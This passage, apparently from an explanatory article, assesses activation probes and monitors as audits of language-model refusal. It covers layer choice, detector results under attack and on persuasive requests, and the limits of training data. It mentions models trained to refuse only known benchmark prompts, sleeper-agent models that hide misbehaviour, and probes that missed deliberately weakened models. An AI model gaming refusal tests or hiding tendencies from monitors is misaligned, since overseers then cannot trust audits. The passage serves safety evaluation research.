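An auditor can also test the wrong layer, token position or part of the product. When Mishra and colleagues measured Latent Guard at each layer, its link with the model's decision at the template's last token appeared only about 40% to 50% of the way through the model, so a test at an earlier layer could miss a difference closely tied to refusal. A model that reasons before answering might decide to refuse only after the prompt has ended. And if a company puts a separate filter in front of its model, the product can refuse reliably even when the model wouldn't.

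Wrongly failing a safe model delays its release. If the developer responds by training for separation, the next audit will also be harder to interpret.

### What refusals on known prompts can hide

The best argument for activation tests is that red-teaming can also miss problems, for example in a model trained to refuse a benchmark's known prompts. If that model's activations on new prompts look unusual, the red team has a reason to investigate before anyone finds a prompt that produces a harmful reply.

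In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues report encouraging results from seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probes on intermediate layers distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy, even when the models went on to comply. A detector that combined several layers missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' refusals did, and its accuracy stayed above 94% under attack.

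The detector's training data limit how far these figures generalize. The harmful examples were 1,000 prompts derived from explicit web images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of home scenes written by an OpenAI model. Liu and colleagues matched the structure of the two sets, but the detector could still have learned differences between their sources. On a more varied collection that included tweets and harmful requests, the detector's AUROC was only 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B.

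Mishra and colleagues' results also give the argument some support. The models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification. At the same false-alarm rate, most activation monitors caught more, up to 26% at the request's last token. When harmful requests had only surface rewording, the models refused 65%, and most monitors at that token caught fewer. The monitors were therefore most useful where the models refused least, although they still missed most of the persuasive requests.

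The strongest example is behaviour that ordinary prompts never trigger. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models with a tendency to misbehave that their normal replies didn't reveal. But Jiang and colleagues' own probe found nothing wrong with the models they had built to give way.
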